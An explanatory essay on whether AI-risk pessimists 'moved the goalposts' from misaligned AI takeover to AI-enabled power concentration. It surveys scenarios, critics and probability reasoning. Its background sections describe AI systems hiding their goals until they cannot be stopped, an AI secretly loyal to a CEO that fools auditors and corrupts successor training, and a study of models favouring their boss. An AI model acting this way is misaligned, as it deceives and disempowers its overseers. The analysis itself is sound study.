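# The charge that AI-risk pessimists moved the goalposts to power concentration

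## Background: the ways AI could take power away from most people

AI safety is a field of research, and now also of lobbying and philanthropy, that deals with the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for all of humanity. Its best-known warning is that AI systems more capable than humans will take control of the world in pursuit of goals nobody meant them to have. Several organisations that give this warning also warn that AI may do exactly what its owners want, and that a few owners may use it to rule everyone else. Some critics think the pessimists (people who give AI catastrophe a high probability) turned to this second danger once their predictions of AI takeover began to look weak.

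Judging that charge requires some care about what each warning means, because the scenarios overlap and people often use a single number to sum up quite different fears.

### Misaligned AI takeover

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humans. "Misaligned" describes only the goals; the systems may be extremely competent. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a long article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the usual reasoning. AI companies want systems that can carry out long plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at most work. Developers train these systems rather than write them line by line, and training can leave a system with a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. For example, researchers trained an AI to win a simple video game race in which it always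 met a shiny coin along the way. When they moved the coin off the shortest route, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost. A far more capable system with a wrong goal would be harder to correct, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. The system would therefore have a reason to gather power, and to hide that it was doing so until humans could no longer stop it.

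The article's main example is an "army of AI copies". A company builds an AI roughly as capable as a human worker and runs hundreds of millions of copies of it. The AI has concealed its goals, and every copy shares them. The copies earn money, do research and speed up robotics, and many people conclude that the danger has passed or never existed. Once the copies make up most of the workforce and nobody can shut them down without wrecking the economy, they act on their concealed goals.

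This scenario ends with AI systems in power. Humans may be dead, or they may live on for as long as that suits the systems.

### Power concentration among humans

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain control over everyone else, and the AI does what that group wants. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar imagines how this might happen. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research and pulls ahead. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models forecast collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could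 seize control openly but don't need to, because their systems already draft most proposals and filter what everyone else learns about them.

Here a handful of people hold power. Everyone else may be poor or comfortable, but has no say.

The deliberate form of this is an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* names AI developers, military leaders, and political leaders who want to entrench themselves as the most likely culprits. Hadshar points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a successful coup in one country might be only a step towards wider concentration of power. Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a country where people still vote and the candidate who offers the nicest material rewards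 wins, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

### Gradual disempowerment

Both of those routes involve a human or machine that seeks power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require one, because humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, with no coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, treats them as a recent class, distinct from older accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

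The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe could play out as follows. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers and staff because rivals that do so decide faster and better. Firms that insist on human managers lose business and close. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, which gives it less reason to care what its citizens want. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described much the same fear: "The models kind of accidentally take over the world" (The Washington Times, 2025).

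In this scenario, it is harder to say who ends up with power. AI systems make most of the decisions in the economy and the state, and this could happen without any person or machine intending it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities even though the economy looks prosperous on paper.

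### Cases that fit more than one description

The same events can lead to a takeover by an AI or by a small group of people. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them. In one ending, the company presses on, and the AI wins the government's trust and eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down, fixes the problem and builds a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. In this scenario, success at alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, prevents the AI from taking over but doesn't settle who should control it.

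An AI that is secretly loyal to one executive is harder to classify. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes such a scenario. OpenBrain's chief executive, afraid that the government will push him aside, has access to an unmonitored AI that never refuses a request. He orders it to tamper with the training of the company's next model, so that the new model appears to follow the published rules but actually aims to serve him. That model passes the loyalty on to its successor. A government committee believes that it shares control. Years later, the chief executive rules from behind a powerless president, as shoguns did with Japan's emperors.

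By the definitions above, this is power concentration, because the AI does what one man wants. But to everyone else at the company and in government, it looks just like a misaligned AI, because it hides its goals, fools its auditors and shapes its successors. The chief executive is not much better able to tell the difference, since he cannot inspect its goals either. The AI Futures Project concedes that a loyal AI and one that is exploiting him, and will later turn on him, would look "basically identical from the outside". If it does turn on him, the case counts as a misaligned takeover instead, even though nothing in the earlier years was different.

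The loyalty may arise without anyone plotting to create it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models whether a company should cut an investment, and changed only whom the model reported to. They also supplied a document showing that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. When the company was about to miss that target, the models raised their recommended cut by about 8 percent of the project's budget if they reported to the chief executive, and by about 4 percent if they reported to an outside auditor. Nobody had asked them to favour the boss, and their instructions told them to be objective. The effect is modest and statistically borderline, three of the eight models did not show it under the chief executive, and all of them are older models. Still, the behaviour is a small real example of misalignment, because no one intended it,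 and it would benefit a human in charge.

Hadshar accepts that human and AI power concentration can't be cleanly separated, and she expects many scenarios to involve some of both. She also notes that the forces behind gradual disempowerment could take influence away from most people and leave a few in power. A researcher who moves from hidden AI goals to secret loyalties is therefore still studying much of the same mechanism, even though the one seeking power is different, so it is awkward to call the move a change of subject.

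### Extinction, disempowerment and p(doom)

People who are disempowered lose the ability to decide their own future, but unlike in extinction, they may survive for a very long time. Writers on AI risk often call both outcomes an "existential catastrophe", a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, since humanity would never regain control. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could also lead to extinction if people can no longer secure the resources that keep them alive.

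Whether disempowerment alone is a catastrophe depends on values as well as predictions. Hadshar grants that people under an all-powerful elite might be materially far better off than the richest are today, but she still considers their political exclusion a grave harm. Judgments of the committee ending of AI 2027 differ widely. The scenario's own summary describes the committee's rule as largely good for the world, while Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a follow-up by the same team, list "an irreversible concentration of power" beside human extinction as the two ways the story ends.

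A person's p(doom), a figure that turns up throughout the debate, is the probability they give to AI leading to catastrophe. The term began as informal shorthand and became widely known in 2023. It has no fixed definition, and even careful published estimates measure different things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report for the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the probability of extinction above 90 percent, but only if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. The AI Futures Project assumed no AI takeover when it guessed how likely a chief executive is to become dictator.

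Two people can therefore give the same p(doom) and fear different things. Suppose both say 20 percent, but one puts 18 points on misaligned AI killing everyone and 2 on a human dictatorship, while the other puts 3 points on misaligned AI killing everyone, 7 on misaligned AI taking control and leaving survivors, and 10 on the dictatorship. If new evidence persuades both to halve their odds of AI takeover in any form, the first person's p(doom) drops to 11 percent and the second's only to 15. Someone who saw only the totals might think the second person was being stubborn, although both had made the same correction. The second person might even have reason to raise the estimate again, because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator.

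### Who is arguing

The pessimists belong to several camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It regards human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence and wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Forethought is a research group whose members include Hadshar and Tom Davidson. A 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *46*) introduces Davidson as someone who studies takeoff speeds (how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and, more recently, the threat of humans using AI to stage a coup.

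Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and 80,000 Hours grew out of their movement. Many of them are also longtermists, who consider the effect of present choices on the far future a leading moral concern. Longtermists see an important similarity between extinction and a dictatorship that never ends, because both would permanently rule out a better future. The second kind of loss is usually called lock-in, which means that an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse.

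The critics of AI-risk arguments are just as mixed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best known, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that future AI systems will be tools under human control and will not pursue their own goals.

### Emphasis and estimate

Below, "emphasis" means the writing, money and working time that go to a risk, and "estimate" means the probability someone gives it. The way 80,000 Hours compares problems shows why the two can diverge. It rates a problem's scale separately from its neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on it. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, while the organisation put the number working on all major AI risks at a few thousand. On that reasoning, an extra researcher may do more good on power concentration even if AI takeover is the bigger danger, and Hadshar's article names takeover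 as the organisation's top-rated problem. The current 80,000 Hours list has both among its "core problems" and puts gradual disempowerment under "emerging priorities".

Conversely, someone may quietly come to think takeover less likely but keep writing about it for years, out of habit or because the stakes still seem high enough. A count of articles or grants will show a shift in emphasis. Evidence that someone's estimate changed has to come from probabilities the same person gave for the same outcome at different times, or from a plain statement that they changed their mind.

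## What the charge says and who makes it

The charge circulates mostly as an informal remark, and the people who make it seldom spell out the steps. The strongest version goes roughly like this. For years, pessimists said that advanced AI would pursue its own goals and take over. Then companies built AI systems that mostly did as they were told, and the prediction began to look weak. Instead of admitting this, the pessimists started warning that an obedient AI would make its owner a dictator, and they kept asking for much the same attention, money and restrictions. On this account, nothing an AI did could reassure them, because they would treat both disobedience and obedience as confirming one of their warnings.

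### The argument in five premises

The accusation rests on five separate claims:

1. The pessimists moved their emphasis from misaligned AI takeover to AI-enabled power concentration.
2. Predictions of AI takeover had already weakened by the time they moved.
3. That weakening caused the move.
4. The people who moved are the same people who had made the takeover predictions.
5. Power concentration was not already part of their case.

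From these, the critics conclude that the pessimists' warnings deserve less trust.

Each premise rules out a more innocent explanation. If takeover still looked as likely as before, the pessimists may have turned to power concentration because fewer people were working on it. If takeover did look less likely, they may still have moved for another reason, such as alarm at a particular government, and the timing would be a coincidence. If the new warnings came from newcomers, nobody swapped one claim for another. And if the pessimists had warned of both dangers from the start, they only put more emphasis on an old part of their case.

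Old articles, forecasts and grants can settle much of this. The third premise is harder to settle because it concerns motives, and someone who shifted their focus to power concentration for a bad reason is unlikely to say so. Insiders' testimony helps, but an insider who explains why "we" shifted may be guessing at everyone else's reasons.

If the pessimists did change the subject to save face, people who can't judge the arguments about AI and rely on the pessimists' judgment instead would have reason to rely on it less. How much less depends on which of them changed the subject, since one research group's conduct is weak evidence about another's. The pessimists' motives don't affect how likely an AI-enabled coup is.

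### The nearest published accusations

No prominent critic appears to have argued in print that the pessimists took up power concentration because their takeover predictions were failing, though several have come close.

Soon after the US election of November 2024, Brian Chau, a writer who opposes AI regulation, wrote in *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* that "numerous AI Doomers" now call diminishing returns obvious and "immediately move the goalposts". He was writing about scaling, the practice of improving AI models by training them with more data and computing power. Bloomberg had just reported that leading companies were getting disappointing results from it, as Chau had predicted for years. He thought the pessimists had based their proposals for AI laws on the belief that scaling would never slow down, and were now acting as if they had known better all along.

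He called this an example of a preference cascade, in which opinion shifts so fast that the staunchest believers pretend they always held the opposite view. His other examples were pandemic lockdowns and diversity hiring. Like critics who make the present charge, he argued that the public should remember the false predictions and not forgive them. But Chau didn't name or quote any pessimist who had reversed position, and he did not mention power concentration. He also relied on a short run of bad news about scaling, and AI models have improved greatly since.

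AI-risk pessimists have repeatedly changed the name of their work, but in Landau-Taylor's account they kept the same claim, which is close to the reverse of what the charge alleges. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) writes that they first called their work "AI safety". When people worried about misinformation and biased algorithms adopted that term, they switched to "AI alignment", which outsiders also took up. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which failed to catch on. According to Landau-Taylor, they changed the label so that nobody would confuse human extinction with smaller concerns.

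Landau-Taylor did accuse the pessimists of silently dropping one claim. The Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, once expected their mental training to make them unusually fit to steer AI. The training disappointed them, and by about 2017 they had dropped the idea. Effective altruists had a similar faith in their own selflessness until 2022, when police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, their second-largest donor, for fraud. Landau-Taylor wrote that both groups came to "quietly withdraw" the claim that they would govern AI better than other people. They did abandon a failed belief without much announcement, though he also called the Rationalists' change of mind a rational response to evidence. However, that belief was about who should be in charge of AI, and dropping it did not change the prediction of takeover.

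He also said that the movement's leading thinkers never committed firmly to an early date for superintelligence, though most of their followers did. This claim complicates the second and fourth premises. If an early date passes uneventfully, it embarrasses the followers more than the leaders.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, made an accusation closer in form to the charge. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in the 27 March 2026 issue of his newsletter The Batch, he accused an "anti-AI coalition" of surveying the public to find whatever message would turn people against AI. He cited a large study by a UK group as evidence that the extinction message had "largely failed". He expected campaigners to talk now about AI-enabled warfare, the environment, jobs and children. He respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but distrusted anyone who merely adopted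 whichever worry was current.

However, Ng was describing a failure to persuade, and a true prediction can fail to persuade. He also doesn't list power concentration among the replacements. If campaigners were choosing their worries for popularity, his account suggests they would have done better with worries about jobs and children.

The practice he objected to exists. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group and jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) sets out a plan to start with people's present worries about AI, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. Some readers will find that manipulative, but it is hard to call it a retreat from catastrophic risks when the plan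 is designed to introduce them.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls extinction "the wrong frame" for building public pressure but denies that this makes the risk any smaller. Its author also praises a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI that used the extinction argument to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians. Campaigners who fit their message to the audience in this way can change their emphasis often without changing their estimates of the risk.

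People sympathetic to the pessimists have also provided support for the charge. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another post on the forum, describes AI safety advocates as increasingly concerned with social problems that they "traditionally ignored or downplayed". Its author welcomes this because it could unite them with AI ethicists, who work mainly on the present harms of AI. The remark supports the first premise and, if the neglect was real, the fifth. But "social problems" covers far more than power concentration, and the author suggests that the advocates' concerns have broadened, so they may still fear takeover as much as ever.

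A critic could also quote the scientist Michael Nielsen. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a rogue system escapes control. He wrote that many people find a rogue system implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk. He does keep the conclusion while changing its main support, but he stated the change openly and said that the point was not new. He was also concerned with how easily anyone might make dangerous technologies, which is a different problem from a few people ruling everyone else.

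Other critics of the pessimists could have made the charge but argued something else. In November 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, argued against the extinction forecast itself. He opened with the extinction ending of AI 2027 and noted that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, had put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker's choice of target suggests he thought the pessimists still held that forecast.

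In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička faults gradual disempowerment scenarios for weak sociology. He argues that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe with little organised resistance, when people who saw it coming would form movements and fight over it. He welcomes their attention to economics and politics as a gain in realism. His list of conventional takeover accounts includes work from 2025 and 2026, so writers were still producing takeover scenarios while others developed gradual disempowerment ones.

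A critic who thinks the takeover story has failed may still fear power concentration. *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reprints a statement in which Sacks, then a White House adviser, said that "Doomer narratives" were wrong and that the most likely dystopia was a combination of corporate and state power.

### The opposite complaint

Another group of critics accuses the pessimists of talking about rogue AI so much that nobody notices who is gaining power. This complaint is much easier to find in print than the goalpost charge, and it predates the alleged move.

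In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Techdirt, a technology blog, quoted critics who objected that the letter ignored existing harms, including "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued that year that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in those companies, and repeated the point two years later in *Artificial Power*.

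*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the general form of this charge the Distraction Argument, which holds that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes attention and resources away from real harms. Some people who make it have harms other than power concentration in mind. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for instance, names misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

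In November 2025, El Louadi made one of the most systematic versions of the complaint in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which challenged AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He sorted AI risks into two levels, placing power concentration with lost jobs and biased systems among the harms people can already observe, and misaligned superintelligence among the speculative ones. He argued that fear of the speculative risks works as an "ideological distraction" from the observable harms because it diverts policy attention, lets the biggest companies pose as the only safe developers, and persuades the public to accept present harms to avoid an apocalypse.

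His evidence that takeover is speculative stops in 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. His summary of AI 2027 also leaves out the ending in which a small committee rules, so one of the two works he accuses of distraction had already warned about concentrated power, though a more distant form of it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of the complaint. They argue that defending humanity against a superintelligence would require central control of AI, which would itself concentrate power. They would rather prevent such concentration, often by making powerful AI more widely available. In their view, the fear of takeover is dangerous because governments might act on it.

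The distraction complaint returned in September 2026, after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way" to sidestep harms that are already known. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that company insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He added that researchers without such companies share the worry, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly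 severe disempowerment. His reply is evidence against a purely commercial motive, but it doesn't show that the warnings leave enough attention for other harms, which was Lennard's main point.

The two complaints therefore fault the pessimists for opposite things. The distraction critics think Yudkowsky and AI 2027 say too much about misaligned AI and too little about concentrated power. If the pessimists responded by writing about concentrated power, they would make the goalpost critics' first premise true.

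Both complaints could be fair if they applied to different years. Perhaps the pessimists neglected power until 2023 or so, as the distraction critics said, and then turned to it when the argument about takeover began to look weak. If so, the older complaint would support the fifth premise by showing that power had not been part of their case. But it would also weaken the third, since the pessimists might have moved because their critics told them to. The complaints of September 2026 fit badly with a general move away from takeover. However, they were mainly aimed at company executives, and the charge also concerns researchers and campaigners.

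The two sets of critics may not mean the same thing by concentrated power. The AI Now Institute and El Louadi are talking about a few companies that already dominate computing and markets. Researchers such as Davidson worry that someone could use AI to take over a state. A critic could consistently say that the pessimists have begun to worry about a future dictator but still ignore the companies that dominate today.

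Both complaints also tend to imply that anyone who stresses one danger must be neglecting or abandoning the other. Not everyone in the debate sees it that way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists step by step. Eight optimists said that the risk comes from human misuse and not from AI acting on its own, which makes misuse a reason to dismiss takeover. Seven pessimists warned that a few organisations or states, or a single system, could use concentrated AI power to control whole populations, and pessimists often argued that human misuse makes autonomous AI more dangerous.

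## How to tell moving the goalposts from changing one's mind

Suppose a researcher wrote about misaligned AI takeover in 2015 and writes about AI-enabled coups today. They may have moved the goalposts by silently replacing a failing claim, openly changed their mind, or taken up a second worry while keeping the first. Across a whole field, the newer writing may also come from newcomers. All of these produce similar publication records. AI-safety researchers were already arguing about how to tell them apart in 2019, when the case for worrying about AI was shifting in other ways.

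### Four histories that look alike

Silent replacement is hard to prove, as an accusation against MIRI shows. In older essays and talks, MIRI researchers often illustrated the danger of AI with stories of requests followed too literally. In one essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Nate Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, usually did what people meant. He thought MIRI should acknowledge that specifying human values had turned out easier than it expected. By his account, MIRI's researchers answered that an AI could understand human values without caring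 about them, and that the hard part had always been making it care.

Barnett accepted that they had always expected trouble getting AI to care about human values. He complained that they had once called both parts hard and now spoke as if only one had mattered. Soares did write in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences would be "no easy task", which fits Barnett's reading. But Rob Bensinger of MIRI had conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such good language ability so early, and called this an update to some of their models. MIRI's argument relied on two claims, one of which had weakened, so the dispute was about how much the argument had depended on that claim, which the old essays don't quantify.

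Silence about a change of mind also doesn't prove that someone is protecting an alarming conclusion. Wei Dai complained in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that early safety researchers had paid too little attention to the possibility that nobody would solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. He wrote that some of them later changed their minds about a pause but never publicly acknowledged the mistake. If he is right, these researchers quietly dropped a hopeful belief.

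Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, updated openly. In a review of his past forecasts, he wrote that he had been wrong to expect developers to spend most of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. He had feared that this would make alignment harder. He added that the mistake did not totally change the picture and that reinforcement learning still scared him. Christiano named the failed expectation and said that it had made him think alignment was easier, so others could judge whether he had changed his mind enough, though a hostile reader could still call this goalpost-moving because the worry survived. His concession may also have come too early, since someone later asked him whether the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, meant he had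 been less wrong than he thought.

It can be hard even to establish that someone has added a concern. In a discussion of how worries about AI had become more diverse, one participant thought that some people, such as the AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe, had raised new concerns, while others, such as Christiano, might only have been explaining publicly what they had always believed. An outsider who dates a belief from its first clear write-up would conclude that both men had added a concern.

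A group's arguments can change because new people join, even if no member changes their mind. One reader of Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) suggested that there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They were already saying so then, but the AI-safety community only later counted them as members. This is the most innocent of the explanations, but it also lets a field's conclusion outlast all of its original reasons, even if every member is honest. People who find none of the field's arguments convincing tend to leave or never join, while people who find any one of them convincing may stay.

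### What a change of arguments proves

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019), Richard Ngo wrote that he had been struck at a conference by how much people's reasons for working on AI safety varied. He listed six arguments, any one of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. In the oldest, which he credited to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI rapidly improves itself and seizes control. In others, AI systems win control of the economy through ordinary competition, or rulers use automated surveillance to make a dictatorship permanent. Ngo considered the variety weak evidence against the arguments. If a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, he wrote, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning towards an answer one already wants.

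He also gave a good reason to be careful with this inference, an analogy he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared that someone would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that a chain reaction would grow much larger than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about these dangers and still been right to worry. The runaway chain reaction never happened, so a campaigner who first warned of that and later warned of deliberate use would have replaced a false claim with a true one.

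David Moss, commenting on Ngo's post, proposed a narrower warning sign. He would worry if people believed a conclusion for one reason, learned that the reason was weak, and switched to a different reason for it. Having several reasons from the start would not concern him, nor would moving between closely related positions as understanding improved. Ngo agreed that the problem was not very serious, but he mentioned a change that fitted neither description. Newer researchers seemed to think that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter, was less likely, even though it was a key part of the oldest argument.

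In a parallel exchange with Dai, Ngo offered three explanations for such changes. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood the proponents, who had perhaps stressed some of their beliefs more than others, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these explained everything. In his view, none reflected badly on anyone, but he thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

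Dai had two objections. First, he wrote that early advocates already held many of the supposedly new beliefs. Yudkowsky's early proposals allowed for flaws in human values, and several people, including Dai, had wanted a single dominant AI partly because they feared that competition among many would end badly. Second, Dai argued that even an important field will have some dissenting newcomers and some founders who change their minds, so these should count against it only if there are more of them than one would expect in such a field. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he had previously known of, so he should become slightly less confident whatever the expected number was. For instance, his opinion of the original arguments might slip from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

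Both men had a point, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the arguments for a real danger have an 80 percent chance of changing noticeably within ten years, and the arguments for an imaginary danger have a 90 percent chance. An observer who is 50 percent confident that a danger is real should drop to about 47 percent on learning that the arguments changed. Now suppose the change is drastic, with most of the founders' reasons gone, and that this happens in 10 percent of fields studying real dangers and 40 percent of fields studying imaginary ones. The observer should then drop from 50 percent to 20. Some change means little, as Dai said, and an observer who discovers far more of it than they had assumed should react more strongly, as Ngo said. Nobody has measured the real frequencies, so it is hard to be more precise than "weak evidence".

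Adamczewski, who wrote his analysis at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, looked more closely at what had changed, beginning with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book treats the alignment problem as the source of the danger and, in his reading, also assumes a discontinuity, a sudden jump in what AI can do. The jump would let one system become far stronger than all its rivals. It would also rule out fixing alignment by trial and error, and would make it likely that a system would behave well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught.

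By 2019 other arguments had become prominent. Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the alignment problem, arguing that misaligned AI systems could spread through the economy until human values no longer shaped the future. Others left alignment aside and warned about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski, who published his analysis "despite significant flaws," observed that the newer arguments were less detailed and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. He accused nobody of bad faith, but he wanted people to say which argument motivated them.

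His point about scale makes it harder to call this goalpost-moving, because a person who stops predicting human extinction and starts warning about war has replaced the original conclusion with a smaller one. The lack of detail is a more serious problem, since a claim that replaces a failing one should have its own support. Another reader of the analysis added that many people who worried about a sudden jump had always put its probability below 50 percent but thought it worth preparing for anyway. They could lower their estimate substantially and still have the same reason to work on it.

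Ben Garfinkel, the original source of many of the ideas in Adamczewski's analysis, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020) that he was "pretty confident" that average views among longtermist effective altruists had really shifted over the previous three years. He said people now gave lower probabilities to discontinuous progress and to the very early arrival of advanced AI. But an average can fall without anyone changing their mind. If ten researchers who give a sudden jump a 50 percent chance are joined by ten who give it a 10 percent chance, the average falls from 50 to 30 percent.

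Some researchers who doubted the old arguments were also less worried overall. The newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* describes four conversations that the research group AI Impacts had with people who were optimistic that AI safety would work out by default. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities fairly unlikely, which was consistent with their optimism. But AI Impacts had picked them for that optimism, so the conversations are little evidence of how the rest of the field behaved.

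### Barnett's question

In 2020 Barnett, who already doubted the main arguments for AI risk, asked why researchers would shift to new arguments if the old ones were sound. He expected researchers to refine sound arguments. Inner alignment is the problem that a trained system may end up with goals other than those its developers trained it towards. Barnett accepted work on it as a refinement because it divided an old problem into two parts. He did not accept Christiano's picture of humanity gradually losing influence as a refinement, because Bostrom had mostly written about a single project that pulls far ahead of everyone else. Another participant objected that writing about a new problem does not show that the older arguments fail. Barnett agreed that the new arguments came from different people, but thought those people would have used the old arguments if they had found them convincing.

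A change in what researchers emphasize doesn't necessarily show that they found their earlier argument wrong. They get little credit for repeating a sound argument, so new work will focus on what earlier work left out. They may also drop an assumption because they no longer need it. A participant in the exchange between Ngo and Dai thought this had happened with self-improvement. Early writers had assumed that an AI would have to do most of the work of making itself superintelligent. As ordinary AI research succeeded, it became more plausible that humans could build all the parts directly. On this account, the argument became stronger because it needed one fewer assumption.

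Barnett's question has more force when the abandoned step was essential. He argued that the sudden jump was such a step, because under gradual progress smaller accidents would warn of larger ones and people would have time to learn from them. Defenders of the newer arguments then need to explain why the warnings would not be enough. One reply in a related discussion was that even decades of worsening accidents might produce only bitter political disagreement, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. This reply is speculative, but it addresses the step that Barnett thought had failed.

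He made a related complaint five years later. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united the AI safety community. They were defending the work of their own company, Mechanize, against people who said it would destroy the world. But the fact that people in a group make different arguments does not show that any of them has switched from one argument to another.

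### A worked example

A hypothetical researcher gives misaligned AI takeover a 40 percent chance. In the remaining 60 percent of futures, she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a small group will use AI to rule everyone else. This puts power concentration at 6 percent and her total risk at 46 percent. New evidence then persuades her to cut takeover to 20 percent. She has learned nothing new about power concentration, so she leaves it at one in ten, but that chance now applies to 80 percent of futures, which raises its overall probability to 8 percent.

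| | Before | After | After, if she keeps the total at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of power concentration if there is no takeover | 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Power concentration overall | 6% | 8% | 26% |
| Total risk | 46% | 28% | 46% |
| Power concentration as a share of total risk | 13% | 29% | 57% |

Power concentration used to make up about 13 percent of her total risk estimate and now makes up about 29 percent. If she divides her working time in the same proportions, she will more than double the share she spends on it, and a count of her articles will show the change of emphasis that the critics describe. But her total has fallen by 18 points because she took the good news about takeover into account.

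Suppose instead that she still says 46 percent. Takeover now accounts for only 20 points, so power concentration has to account for the other 26, which means its chance in the futures without a takeover must rise from 10 percent to 32.5 percent. If she hasn't changed her mind about the futures in which she never expected a takeover, they still contribute 6 points. The other 20 points must then come from the 20 percent of futures in which she used to expect a takeover but no longer does, so she would have to believe that every one of those futures ends in rule by a small group.

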